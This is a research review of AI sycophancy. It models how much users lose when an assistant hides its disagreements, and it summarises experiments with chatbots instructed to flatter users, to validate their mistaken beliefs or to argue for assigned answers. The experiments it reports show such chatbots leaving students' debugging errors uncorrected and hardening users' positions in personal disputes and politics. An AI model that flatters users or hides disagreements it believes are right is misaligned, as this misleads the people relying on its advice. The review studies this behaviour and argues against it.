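Jones and colleagues pooled conversations in which the AI's record could not predict whether its current answer was right. When the AI disagreed with people, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 71% if it was wrong (u = 0.81 and v = 0.71 in the earlier notation). The gap was wider when people were more confident. The researchers estimated acceptance rates of 83% and 82% for people halfway up the confidence scale, and 77% and 60% for people at 90% confidence. The study's AI set out to persuade people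 of an assigned answer, which ordinary assistants don't do, and the researchers did not pay participants for accuracy, so both rates may be lower in everyday use.

### How much feedback helps

Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in AI starts high and mostly falls from there. An earlier paper, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), also found that people expect AI to outperform humans and need considerable evidence to change their minds. Participants received feedback after each set of problems, and they revised their view of another person's or an AI's ability quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. After 16 sets, they still expected the low-accuracy agents to do about as well as themselves, although those agents did much worse than the average participant.

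Everyday feedback may also be one-sided, because users have more reason to check an answer when the assistant disagrees with them. In the running example, the disagreements an assistant voices are right 63% of the time whether it hides half its disagreements or none. A user who checks only those disagreements will think the two assistants are equally good and miss the 12 mistakes per 100 questions that the sycophantic one left uncorrected.

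### What it means to punish disagreement

People might "punish" an assistant for disagreeing by giving less weight to the advice it gave, by trusting it less afterward, or by liking it less. The evidence for each of these is different.

In all four of Jones and colleagues' experiments, people were less likely to switch answers when they were more confident in their initial one. This is partly reasonable, since confidence can be a sign of being right. People can still accept advice that contradicts them. In experiment 1, they adopted the AI's contrary answer to the fifth question 79% of the time, and Schultze and colleagues' student participants gave the least weight to advice that nearly matched their own estimate.

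There is stronger evidence that disagreement lowers trust in later advice. Pescetelli and Yeung analysed agreements and disagreements separately to distinguish this effect from how much weight people give the current advice. In their second experiment, advisors who usually agreed with participants had more influence than those who usually disagreed, both when they agreed and when they disagreed. If people only discounted disagreement as it happened, an advisor's record of agreement would not have mattered. Jaquiery and Yeung's participants, when they had no feedback, also chose whichever of two advisors agreed with them more often.

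These experiments compared advisors with each other rather than with a neutral one, so they can't show whether agreement raised trust or disagreement lowered it. The effect on influence was modest, especially with feedback. In the second experiment, the advisors who agreed less did so 60% of the time, close to the 62% expected of an accurate, independent assistant. Such an assistant would therefore have somewhat less influence than one that agreed more. Whether it should change its answers to agree more is a separate question.

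These studies give little evidence on whether disagreement makes people like an advisor less. Pescetelli and Yeung asked about likeability in their second and third experiments but merged the answers into the competence score. Jaquiery and Yeung collected likeability ratings but did not analyse them because the questionnaire was generally uninformative. Participants in Jones and colleagues' first experiment liked the unhelpful AI less than the helpful one. Both disagreed equally often, so people were reacting to the unhelpful AI's known mistakes, not to disagreement. Flattery early in a conversation predicted that the AI would persuade someone, but the researchers did not vary the flattery experimentally, so it may not have caused the persuasion. Experiments that vary how agreeable an assistant is give more direct evidence about satisfaction.

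## The agreement level that gives the best joint accuracy

In a study by Jones and colleagues, participants gave up right answers almost as readily as wrong ones when an AI argued against them. How much this harms a user's final decisions depends on how often the assistant disagrees and how often it is right when it does. A small model combines these quantities.

The model covers yes/no questions and assumes that users keep their answer whenever the assistant agrees. Joint accuracy is then

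J = p − p(1 − a)v + (1 − p)(1 − b)u

Users start out right on a share p of questions. The assistant contradicts a right answer on p(1 − a) of all questions, and users abandon their answer on a share v of those, which gives the loss in the second term. The third term is the gain when the assistant contradicts a wrong answer and users switch. In the running example, the assistant contradicts 14 right answers and 24 wrong ones per 100 questions, so J is 70 − 14v + 24u per 100.

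### How often people switch

Berger and colleagues estimated both rates from their ten datasets, which contain 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people. Besides skin lesions, deepfakes and headlines, the datasets cover colonoscopy videos, online reviews and predictions of whether an offender would be rearrested. Most of the AI systems were classifiers that gave a verdict, sometimes with a probability, but could not produce arguments for it. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, so u = 0.34 and v = 0.20.

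The researchers could count switches directly in six datasets, where the same people judged each item with and without advice. In the other four, they compared an advised group with a separate unaided group. If 40% of the unaided group disagreed with the AI about a headline and only 30% of the advised group did, the estimated uptake is 10/40, or 25%. When the advised group disagreed with the AI more often than the unaided group did, the researchers set the estimate to zero, which tends to raise the averages. Some of the switching may also be ordinary inconsistency. In the colonoscopy studies, for example, doctors gave their second diagnosis at least two weeks after the first.

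The paper's accuracy figures suggest that the true uptake rates are lower than 34% and 20%. People with advice were about 5.5 points more accurate than people without it when the AI was right, and 5.3 points less accurate when it was wrong, for a net gain of about 3 points. Uptake rates of 34% and 20% would have produced a net gain of 4.5 points, so rates of about 20% and 9% would fit the accuracy figures better. The direction of the results below is therefore more reliable than their size.

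Berger and colleagues, whose main interest is a procedure in which a second person settles disagreements, explain these rates with signal detection theory. The theory describes how people pick out a real signal from noise. Here the signal is correct advice, so u is the hit rate and v the false alarm rate. Two numbers describe the user:

discrimination: d′ = z(u) − z(v)

response bias: c = −½ [z(u) + z(v)]

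The function z turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. A d′ of zero means the user can't tell right advice from wrong, and a positive c means the user is reluctant to switch. The pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take either.

In the conversations that Jones and colleagues pooled, u was 0.81 and v was 0.71, which gives d′ of about 0.32 and c of about −0.72. People talking to a persuasive AI were far more willing to switch but no better at judging when they should switch.

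Willingness seems much easier to change than discrimination. Berger and colleagues found no clear pattern of better discrimination when the AI explained its answers. Less accurate people were also no more willing to take advice than accurate ones, despite having more to gain. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), more detailed advice and explanations raised the share of trials in which people responded correctly to the AI from 61.8% to 66.9%. The increase came only from people following the AI more often, which helps when it is right on 75% of trials. They did not get better at spotting its mistakes.

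### Equal accuracy, different agreement

Combining the formula for J with the earlier equations for A and q gives

J = p + ½(u + v)(q − p) + ½(u − v)(1 − A)

The first term added to p is what users gain because the assistant is more accurate than they are, and it grows with their general willingness to switch. The second is what they gain by accepting disagreements more often when the assistant is right than when it is wrong. This second gain shrinks as the agreement rate rises, because users have fewer disagreements to choose from.

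With p and q fixed, each extra point of agreement therefore changes J by ½(v − u) points, or −0.07 points at the pooled rates. To agree on two more questions per 100 without changing its accuracy, an assistant has to confirm one more of the user's right answers and one more of the wrong ones. On average, confirming the right answer increases the user's correct decisions by 0.20, and confirming the wrong one reduces them by 0.34.

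The table applies this to five advisors, each right 80% of the time, and a user who is right 70% of the time. Three of the advisors appeared in the first table of virtual advisors. The other two have the lowest and highest agreement rates possible at these accuracies.

| Advisor | Agreement (A) | Right answers contradicted, per 100 questions | Wrong answers contradicted, per 100 questions | Joint accuracy (J) |
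|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts every wrong answer | 50% | 20 | 30 | 76.2% |
| Low agreement | 60% | 15 | 25 | 75.5% |
| Independent | 62% | 14 | 24 | 75.4% |
| High agreement | 80% | 5 | 15 | 74.1% |
| Confirms every right answer | 90% | 0 | 10 | 73.4% |

Less agreement is better here, but only slightly, since a 40-point difference in agreement changes joint accuracy (J) by less than three points. At a fixed agreement rate, each extra point of the assistant's accuracy adds 0.27 points to J, about four times the gain from lowering agreement by one point. If users accept right and wrong disagreements equally often, the agreement rate drops out of the formula, leaving J = p + u(q − p).

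*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment close to this comparison. Volunteers on a citizen-science site judged from video clips whether a blood vessel in a mouse's brain was flowing or stalled, with help from one of three simulated assistants that were equally accurate but made different mistakes. The volunteers were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones. They improved with an assistant that rarely missed a stall but often called a flowing vessel stalled, because they could easily reject those false alarms.

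In the model's terms, that assistant made its mistakes where v was low. Its designers could arrange this because they knew what the volunteers were good at. An assistant can't move up the table just by disagreeing more, because contradicting people at random lowers its own accuracy. It would have to know which of the user's answers are wrong.

The benefit also varied with skill. Novices became more accurate but did not match the AI, and highly skilled volunteers generally kept or improved their own accuracy. Results varied most among people who were about as accurate as the AI.

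### The cost of hiding disagreements

A sycophantic assistant doesn't keep its accuracy fixed. Take again the assistant that hides a share s of its disagreements, right and wrong ones equally often. Every hidden disagreement is one that can't change the user's mind, so

J = p + (1 − s)[(1 − p)qu − p(1 − q)v]

The expression in square brackets is the benefit of the assistant's disagreements when it voices all of them, which is 5.4 points in the running example. The table compares users who switch at the pooled rates with users who always follow the assistant and users who judge every disagreement correctly.

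| Disagreements hidden | Agreement (A) | J at the pooled rates | J if users always follow | J if users judge perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75.4% | 80% | 94% |
| A quarter | 71.5% | 74.0% | 77.5% | 88% |
| Half | 81% | 72.7% | 75% | 82% |
| All | 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

When an assistant hides half its disagreements, joint accuracy falls by 2.7 points for typical users, 5 points for users who always follow the assistant, and 12 points for perfect judges. The better people are at using advice, the more they lose when the assistant hides it. Half of the typical user's loss comes from the higher agreement rate, and half comes from the drop in the assistant's accuracy from 80% to 75%. Because of that drop, this assistant does worse than the high-agreement advisor in the previous table, although the two agree with the user about equally often.

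The expression in brackets is negative if the assistant is inaccurate enough. For a user who is right 70% of the time, this happens when an independent assistant is right less than about 58% of the time. So at the pooled rates, an assistant that is right 60% of the time does slightly more good than harm by voicing its disagreements, even though it is less accurate than the user.

### How much better could users do?

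Even with an assistant that hides nothing, the typical user reaches 75.4% accuracy and would have done better by always following it. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that a human-AI team should beat the better of the person alone and the AI alone. That baseline is 80% here. They also note that many studies find teams do worse than the AI alone.

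Reaching the 94% in the table takes hindsight, so it is not a fair target. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes judging reliance by outcome, where a user should accept advice exactly when it turns out to be right, from judging it by strategy, where the user should accept advice when they can expect the AI to do better than they would. A user who is equally sure of every answer and gets no explanation can't tell in which disagreements the AI is right, so the best strategy is to accept its answer in all of them, which gives 80% accuracy.

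A user who knows which of their answers are unreliable can do better. The user from earlier is well calibrated, and is 90% sure of half their answers and 50% sure of the rest. They would be right 85% of the time if they kept the first half and took the assistant's answers on the others. Guo and colleagues take this kind of optimal use of the available information as their benchmark.

If our user switches at the pooled rates, regardless of how sure they are, they reach 75.4% accuracy, 9.6 points below the benchmark. A user who switched just as rarely, but only on the questions where switching helped most, would reach 76.6%. So about 1.2 points of the shortfall come from accepting the wrong disagreements and 8.4 from accepting too few.

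The signal detection account supports the same conclusion. In the running example, users with the same weak discrimination but no reluctance to switch (c = 0) would reach 78.2% accuracy. With the best possible bias, which means accepting nearly everything, they would reach 80.4%. An assistant can't recover most of this lost accuracy by disagreeing more openly, because the loss comes from how users respond.

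### When to voice a disagreement

An assistant usually has some idea of which of its disagreements are likely to be right, so it doesn't have to voice or hide them indiscriminately. Let x be the chance that the assistant's answer is right on a question where it disagrees with the user, given everything it knows, including how sure the user seems. On a yes/no question, the user is right with chance 1 − x. Voicing the disagreement then changes the chance of a correct final decision by

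xu − (1 − x)v

This is positive when the odds that the assistant is right, x/(1 − x), are greater than v/u. With the pooled rates, v/u is 0.59, so the assistant should voice its disagreement whenever x is above 37%. If users accept right and wrong disagreements equally often, the threshold is 50%.

With a threshold below 50%, an assistant will sometimes raise answers that are probably wrong. This makes sense if users can filter them, because users lose little from a wrong objection that they mostly reject and gain more from a right one. The assistant does not have to pretend to be convinced. It can say that its own reading favors a different answer but that the user is more likely to be right. Below the threshold, it can agree honestly because it estimates that the user's answer is better.

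For the user with sure and shaky answers, the independent assistant is right 31% of the time when it disagrees with a sure answer, so it should go along with the user. When it disagrees with a shaky answer, it is right 80% of the time, so it should say that it disagrees. The table again assumes that users switch at the pooled rates on both kinds of question.

| What the assistant does | Agreement (A) | Joint accuracy (J) |
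|---|---|---|
| Voices every disagreement | 62% | 75.4% |
| Voices only those about shaky answers | 75% | 75.8% |
| Hides about a third of its disagreements at random | 75% | 73.5% |

The last two assistants agree with the user equally often, but one does better than full disclosure and the other does worse, so an audit of the agreement rate alone could not distinguish them.

The rule works only if the assistant can tell which of its disagreements are sound. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a signal detection model to show that an AI with this ability can lead people to better decisions than a more accurate AI that lacks it.

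### Testing selective advice

*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies similar ideas to a model of a series of decisions. Its machine takes into account how likely a person is to follow its advice, and it can withhold advice.

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) tested selective advice on 1,096 people. Each participant estimated the risk that each of 50 criminal defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. After giving their own estimate, some participants always saw an algorithm's estimate and some never did. Others saw it only when a second program, trained on earlier participants' estimates, predicted that the algorithm's estimate would be more accurate than theirs. The score is one minus the squared error, so higher is better.

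| When the algorithm's estimate appeared | Average score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| At random | 0.755 |
| Always | 0.770 |
| When the program predicted it would help | 0.781 |
| Only when it really was more accurate (known in hindsight) | 0.825 |

Selective advice did better than constant advice, and the gap to the last row shows how much a better selector could add. The program aimed to show advice when the algorithm had a better than 50% chance of beating the person, and it chose the right moments 74% of the time. The experiment differs from sycophancy because participants saw nothing when the program held advice back, whereas a sycophantic assistant would have told them they were right.

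### The threshold depends on the user

Other studies give very different values of u and v. Many report u as "relative AI reliance" and 1 − v as "relative self-reliance", the terms *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model's help. When they had been wrong, they adopted 64% of the model's correct answers, and when the model was wrong, they gave up 35% of their own correct answers. They adopted far more of both its correct and its incorrect answers when it cited a source that they judged to support the answer.

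The trivia experts in *AI, Take the Wheel* were much more discerning. They played in teams, and each team gave an answer before seeing suggestions with explanations from two AI systems. Among confident teams whose answer matched neither AI's, those that were wrong switched to the correct answer 92% of the time when an AI had suggested it. Those that were right switched to a wrong answer only 9% of the time.

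Jones and colleagues' results depend on how sure people were of their answers. In the first conversation, about an answer people had been confident in, the AI persuaded them 84% of the time when it disagreed and was right, and 57% of the time when it disagreed and was wrong (pooling the first two experiments). In the last conversation of the first experiment, about an answer they were very unsure of, a disagreeing AI persuaded them 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, though that difference could be due to chance.

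| People and advice | u | v | Voice the disagreement if its chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pooled datasets | 34% | 20% | 37% |
| Physicians, all answers | 64% | 35% | 36% |
| Physicians, with a supporting source | 77% | 65% | 46% |
| Physicians, without one | 34% | 8% | 19% |
| AI conversation, confident people | 84% | 57% | 40% |
| AI conversation, all disagreements | 81% | 71% | 47% |
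| AI conversation, very unsure people | 76% | 82% | 52% |
| Confident trivia teams | 92% | 9% | 9% |

The trivia questions had many possible answers, so the AI and the team could both be wrong. The rule still works when stated as odds, because swapping one wrong answer for another doesn't change accuracy. For those teams, 9% means odds of about one to ten that the AI is right and the team wrong, rather than the reverse.

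For an assistant that people talk to, 50% looks like the safer default threshold. If the true threshold is 37% and the assistant uses 50%, each disagreement it wrongly withholds lowers the user's chance of deciding correctly by at most 0.07. If it uses 37% with users who behave like those in the pooled conversations, voicing a disagreement that has a 37% chance of being right lowers their chance of deciding correctly by 0.15. An assistant that argues well should be slower to raise objections it doesn't believe, because its users are less able to filter out the wrong ones.

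### No single best percentage

The best agreement rate follows from the rule and can't be set in advance. The next table varies only the user's accuracy, keeping the independent assistant's accuracy at 80% and the rates of switching at their pooled values. It assumes that the user and the assistant are each as reliable on one question as on any other.

| User's accuracy (p) | Chance the assistant is right when they disagree | J if it voices every disagreement | Agreement rate that gives the best J |
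|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 61.6% | 50% |
| 70% | 63% | 75.4% | 62% |
| 85% | 41% | 85.7% | 71% |
| 90% | 31% | 89.1% | 100% |
| 95% | 17% | 92.6% | 100% |

A user who is right 90% of the time is slightly better off if this assistant never contradicts them. A user who is guessing gains almost 12 points from an assistant that contradicts them half the time. The jump from 71% to 100% occurs because the table treats all questions alike. A real assistant knows some subjects very well and should still correct an expert on those.

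Averages over all questions can also hide how much a person and an algorithm differ in what they are good at, which affects their joint accuracy. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, give an example with two kinds of case, in which the person has an average error of 0.75 and the algorithm 0.50. The person gives the algorithm most of the weight on one kind of case and little on the other. With these averages and weights held fixed, the person using the algorithm has an average error of 0.53 if their strengths differ moderately, which is slightly worse than the algorithm alone. If their strengths differ more, the error is 0.45, which is better than either alone.

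Donahue and colleagues also prove that when a person using an algorithm does better than either would alone, there is at least one kind of case where the person would have done better without it. A fixed target for agreement can't adjust to these differences, so it would make an assistant contradict experts too often on their own subjects and beginners too rarely.

### What the model leaves out

The rates u and v are averages over very different people. A u of 0.34 could mean that everyone accepts about a third of correct disagreements, or that about a third of users accept all of them and the rest accept none. J is the same either way, but an assistant could choose better if it could identify which kind of user it had. Uncertainty in the rates affects the threshold less than it affects J. Lower rates of 20% and 9%, which fit Berger and colleagues' accuracy figures, would put the threshold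 at about 32% but cut the benefit of the independent assistant's disagreements from 5.4 points to about 3.5.

How often people adopt correct advice also varies with the situation. In the trivia tournament, when one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, teams failed to adopt the right answer in 64.5% of 31 cases. When neither AI had confirmed the wrong answer, they failed in only 2% of 967 cases, although in many of those they already had little confidence in their own answer. If the confirmation caused even part of that difference, an assistant that agrees with a mistake also makes it harder for anyone else to correct.

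How often people see advice may also affect how much they follow it. Noti and Chen's participants adopted the algorithm's exact estimate 74% of the time when they saw it only for selected decisions and 31% when they saw it for every decision. Even among people who saw it for randomly chosen decisions, those who saw it less often followed it more. The model holds u and v fixed, so we can't use it to tell whether an assistant gains influence over later decisions by agreeing more now.

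Correlated errors make disagreements rarer, as in Berger and colleagues' data. The main formula for J still holds, because a and b can take any values. The formula for hidden disagreements assumes that errors are independent, so for these data it would overstate the benefit of voicing all hidden disagreements by about 0.4 points.

The model ignores the time it takes to read and weigh an objection. If hearing a disagreement is one-twentieth as bad for the user as making a wrong decision, the threshold with the pooled rates rises from 37% to 46%. It could be higher still for trivial questions.

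Finally, J counts every mistake equally. When mistakes differ in cost, the assistant should speak up if

x / (1 − x) > (v / u) × (cost of giving up a right answer / cost of keeping a wrong one)

Suppose getting ill from the leftover rice is 20 times as bad as throwing good rice away. If the user thinks the rice is safe, the assistant should object if there is at least a 3% chance that it isn't. If the user thinks it is unsafe, the assistant should argue for keeping it only if it is at least 92% sure that the rice is safe.

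## Experiments that make an assistant agree more or less

In the model, an assistant that hides its disagreements usually makes its users' final decisions less accurate. Several research groups have tested similar claims on people by giving a language model different instructions, so that one version agrees with people more than another, and comparing what people then decided, believed or preferred. The results look contradictory at first. In one experiment, a chatbot that mostly supported people's first leanings still moved them away from those leanings. In others, agreeable chatbots made people more extreme or less willing to make up after a quarrel.

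### Three minutes with a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether chatting with an AI pushes people further in the direction they already favor. They took 30 decision tasks from an earlier economics study, so they couldn't pick tasks that suited a particular result. Each of the 1,500 participants did ten of them. The tasks included dividing money with a stranger, splitting an investment between savings and a stock fund, and estimating a tax bill.

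After reading a task, participants said which way they were leaning. On some tasks they then decided straight away, and on others they first talked to a chatbot for about three minutes. This was either an ordinary chatbot or one with an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. Both chatbots ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, and the suggested opening message included the participant's leaning.

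The main measure was the gap between the final choices of people who initially leaned one way and those who leaned the other. A chatbot that entrenches people's initial leanings should widen this gap.

| Before deciding | Chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | Gap between the two groups (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | – | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 |
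| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The estimated effect was a narrowing in 25 of the 30 tasks, although most of these estimates were too uncertain to mean much individually. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict what a sycophantic chatbot would do in these tasks, and 82% expected it to widen the gap.

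This probably happened because people learned something. Someone who leans toward a risky investment has probably thought less about the reasons against it, so a few new arguments against it can affect them more than many familiar arguments for it. Errors on tasks with a right answer also fell by 0.12, which suggests that the chats didn't merely make people choose more erratically. Extra thinking time doesn't explain the result either, because both chatbots had the same time limits and only the ordinary one clearly narrowed the gap.

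The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Part of the effect comes from three tasks with only two options. When the researchers used people's confidence that one option was best instead of their choice on those tasks, the narrowing of the gap fell from 0.22 to 0.13. A smaller gap also may not be an improvement, because the experiment can't show whether people who changed their answers decided better on the 23 tasks without an objectively right answer.

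The more sycophantic chatbot removed most of the narrowing, so agreement does affect people. But it left the gap between the two groups about where it would have been with no chat, and the difference was not significant. If the researchers had tested only the two chatbots, they would have found the groups 0.18 standard deviations further apart with the more sycophantic one, and readers might have concluded that it made people more extreme.

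### Novices with mistaken ideas

Agreement hurt users much more in *Invisible Saboteurs*, where Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied people who were likely to start out wrong. The researchers planted four mistakes in each of two prediction models. They gave 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning 10–15 minutes to repair each model, with help from a different chatbot each time.

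Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate program, which had the solutions, first identified the student's mistaken beliefs and passed them on to the chatbot. One chatbot had instructions to validate the student's beliefs anyway. The other had no such instructions and generally corrected the mistaken ones.

On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Individual results varied widely, but the difference between the chatbots was statistically significant (p = 0.003).

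Students trusted the sycophantic chatbot no more than the corrective one. They put mistaken ideas to both about equally often and acted on the replies about equally often. But following unhelpful advice made up 47% of their interactions with the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% with the corrective one. One student asked about a problem that didn't exist, received irrelevant code that seemed to confirm the problem, and spent much of the session trying to get that code to run.

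This harm is probably larger than an ordinary assistant would cause. The corrective chatbot had information on which beliefs were wrong, whereas a real assistant would sometimes "correct" a belief that was right. The researchers also encouraged students to start from their own theories. In pilot sessions, when people just asked what was wrong with the code, the two chatbots behaved much alike because people hadn't stated a belief to agree with. And since nobody worked without a chatbot, the study can't show whether the sycophantic one was worse than no help.

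Still, there is good reason to expect a larger effect here than in Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks. Their participants made one decision after hearing arguments on both sides, even from the more sycophantic chatbot. Bo and colleagues' students took many steps in a row, so later steps built on any early mistake the chatbot confirmed. The students were also often wrong, which is when the model predicts that users gain most from an assistant that contradicts them.

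Correction did not always work. One student insisted that a model was not overfitting (learning quirks of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones). The student ignored the corrective chatbot's explanation that it was, and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because of the correction.

### Quarrels and politics

Agreeable AI looks worse in studies of personal conflicts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which seems to mean 49 percentage points. One set of test cases used forum posts whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, so the human rate was zero. The models still took the writer's side about half the time.

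The paper also reports three experiments with 2,405 people. An earlier version with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them in detail. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute based on such a post and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the crowd that they were at fault. In the other, 800 people exchanged eight rounds of messages with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic AI about a real conflict from their past. All answers were on seven-point scales.

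| Effect of the sycophantic AI, compared with the other AI | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

"Repair" meant apologizing, putting things right or changing one's own behavior. The effects were much smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they already knew the story and had views on it. The sycophantic AI also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain why people felt less need to make amends.

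Both experiments compared an agreeable AI with a critical one, and neither included people who got no AI advice. *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior* (Petrova, 2026) describes the comparison AI in the live chats as designed to push back. The difference between the groups could therefore come from agreement making people more stubborn, criticism making them more contrite, or both.

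Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophantic AI with a neutral version that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In a study of 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with the sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. In a separate three-week trial, users of the sycophantic AI felt surer of their views than users of a challenging AI, but not significantly surer than users of the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but these results suggest that criticism accounts for a good part of the difference in their experiments.

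If the user is in the wrong, this distinction matters little in practice, since an AI that merely agrees still fails to correct them. It matters more if the user is in the right, because a critical AI could talk them into apologizing for something that wasn't their fault. These experiments could not detect that mistake, because a crowd had judged the user to be at fault in all the imagined disputes, and nobody established who was right in the live chats.

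Political attitudes can move in both directions. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with the ordinary model, others with a version that validated their views or one that questioned their views. A control group talked about cats and dogs. Later experiments added abortion, immigration and healthcare, and used newer models.

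The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeable ones did the opposite. Standard models, which are closest to what most people use, had no effect on political attitudes, according to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary of this work.

An ordinary chatbot did not make people more extreme in either the political or the economic experiments, so the two sets of results conflict less than they first appear to. It narrowed differences on unfamiliar tasks but did not change political attitudes, probably because people have already heard most of the arguments about gun control and have less to learn from a short chat. People may also identify more with their politics than with how they divide three dollars. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy could have stronger effects on such questions. They found no significant difference between moral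 and other tasks, but their moral tasks were mostly about sharing money or supporting a policy, not about personal conflicts such as a quarrel with a friend.

The results also depend on what the researchers measured. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded choices, many of which affected participants' pay. Cheng and colleagues asked whether people were willing to apologize, not whether they did, and Rathje and colleagues asked people to rate their attitudes. Even within one experiment, one measure can change while another doesn't. After people talked to Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot, their choices moved closer together, but their confidence that the best answer lay on the side they had first favored did not change significantly.

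### Arguments and flattery

A chatbot can agree by offering arguments for the user's view, by praising the user, or by doing both. The arguments seem to affect users' decisions and beliefs much more than the praise does.

In their third experiment, Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots gave facts about the political topic, while others only validated or disagreed with the user. One-sided facts were the main reason attitudes became more extreme and more certain, and validation was the main reason people enjoyed the conversation.

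Conlon and Schwardmann found something similar by rating the transcripts of their chats. The share of arguments on the user's side was the best predictor of how much a chatbot narrowed the gap, followed by its expressed agreement and then flattery. They compared existing conversations and did not experimentally vary flattery, but the result fits with Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, in which enthusiastic praise alone did not stop people from finding the rule.

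Cheng and colleagues also tested tone. Petrova reports that a warmer, more informal style did not change the effect of affirming what the user had done. Whether people thought the advice came from a human or a machine did not change it either, although they generally trusted the advice more when they thought a human had written it.

An assistant could therefore be friendly without making its users more extreme, as long as it includes the facts on the other side. A dry, neutral tone would not protect users from one-sided evidence, and they might not notice the slant. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people tended to see even explicitly sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

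### Do users want more agreement?

Naveed and Fain offer the clearest example of people disliking a more accurate assistant. They tested a default version of GPT-5.4-mini, with no special instructions, and three versions with different instructions. The "objective" version was instructed to be respectful, judge claims on their merits, and keep its position when the user objected unless they offered new evidence or a good reason. The "soft" version was instructed to be supportive and disagree only gently, and the "hard" version to put agreement ahead of accuracy.

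The researchers first tested each version on factual questions, with a simulated user who repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. They then ran two studies with real people. In the first, 200 people discussed policy questions, and in the second, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written.

| Version | Final accuracy under pressure | Average improvement in emails (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 0.34 |
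| Default | 59.6% | 0.29 |
| Soft | 44.7% | 0.32 |
| Hard | 8.7% | 0.24 |

All four versions scored 53–54% on a separate test with no pressure from a user, so the instructions changed whether the model kept its answers under pressure, not its underlying accuracy.

People who discussed policy with the objective version rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the default, and their trust at 3.73, compared with 4.26. They also found it less respectful than any of the other three versions. The accuracy figures come from the simulated user, not from these discussions, in which people were not choosing between right and wrong answers. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed tone along with agreement, so people may have disliked how the objective version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

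The email study found no significant difference in the quality of the final drafts, as graded by another AI model, although people who used the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 9 for the default. However, the task was to write a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, which left little room for a serious misconception. The study could also have missed a useful difference, because its estimate for the objective version ranges from 0.13 points worse than the default to 0.18 points better, and the average improvement across all versions of the assistant was only 0.30.

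The next table adds the other studies. Whether people preferred the more agreeable assistant depended mostly on what it was up against.

| Study | Comparison | What users preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Sycophantic or critical | Sycophantic: quality ratings 9% higher, more trust, more willing to return |
| Rathje and colleagues | Sycophantic or disagreeable | Sycophantic |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging | 54.6% chose the sycophantic one |
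| Naveed and Fain | Default or objective | Default |
| Naveed and Fain | Soft or hard sycophantic, or default | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | More sycophantic or ordinary | Ordinary, by a small margin |
| Bo and colleagues | Sycophantic or corrective | No significant difference in helpfulness, reliability or enjoyment |

People generally liked agreeable assistants more than critical ones, but they did not like an ordinary assistant any better when researchers made it more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful (by 0.07 points out of 5) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03).

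One explanation is that ordinary assistants already agree about as much as most users want. In three tests, Naveed and Fain's default version sided with the user's stated view on 72–80% of questions. An assistant that ignored the user would do so on about 50%. Conlon and Schwardmann tried their opening messages on 54 other models from eight companies, and every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. They suggest that companies may have already tuned their models to the level of agreement users like best. They also found no significant trend toward more sycophancy in models released since 2024.

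Users seem to care more about other qualities than about sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated GPT-5.2 as more useful than the older GPT-4o by 0.18 points, over twice the difference that sycophancy made. When participants could use a chat on the current task or save it for a later one, they used it more often on tasks with a right answer and less often on moral ones, which suggests they wanted information more than approval.

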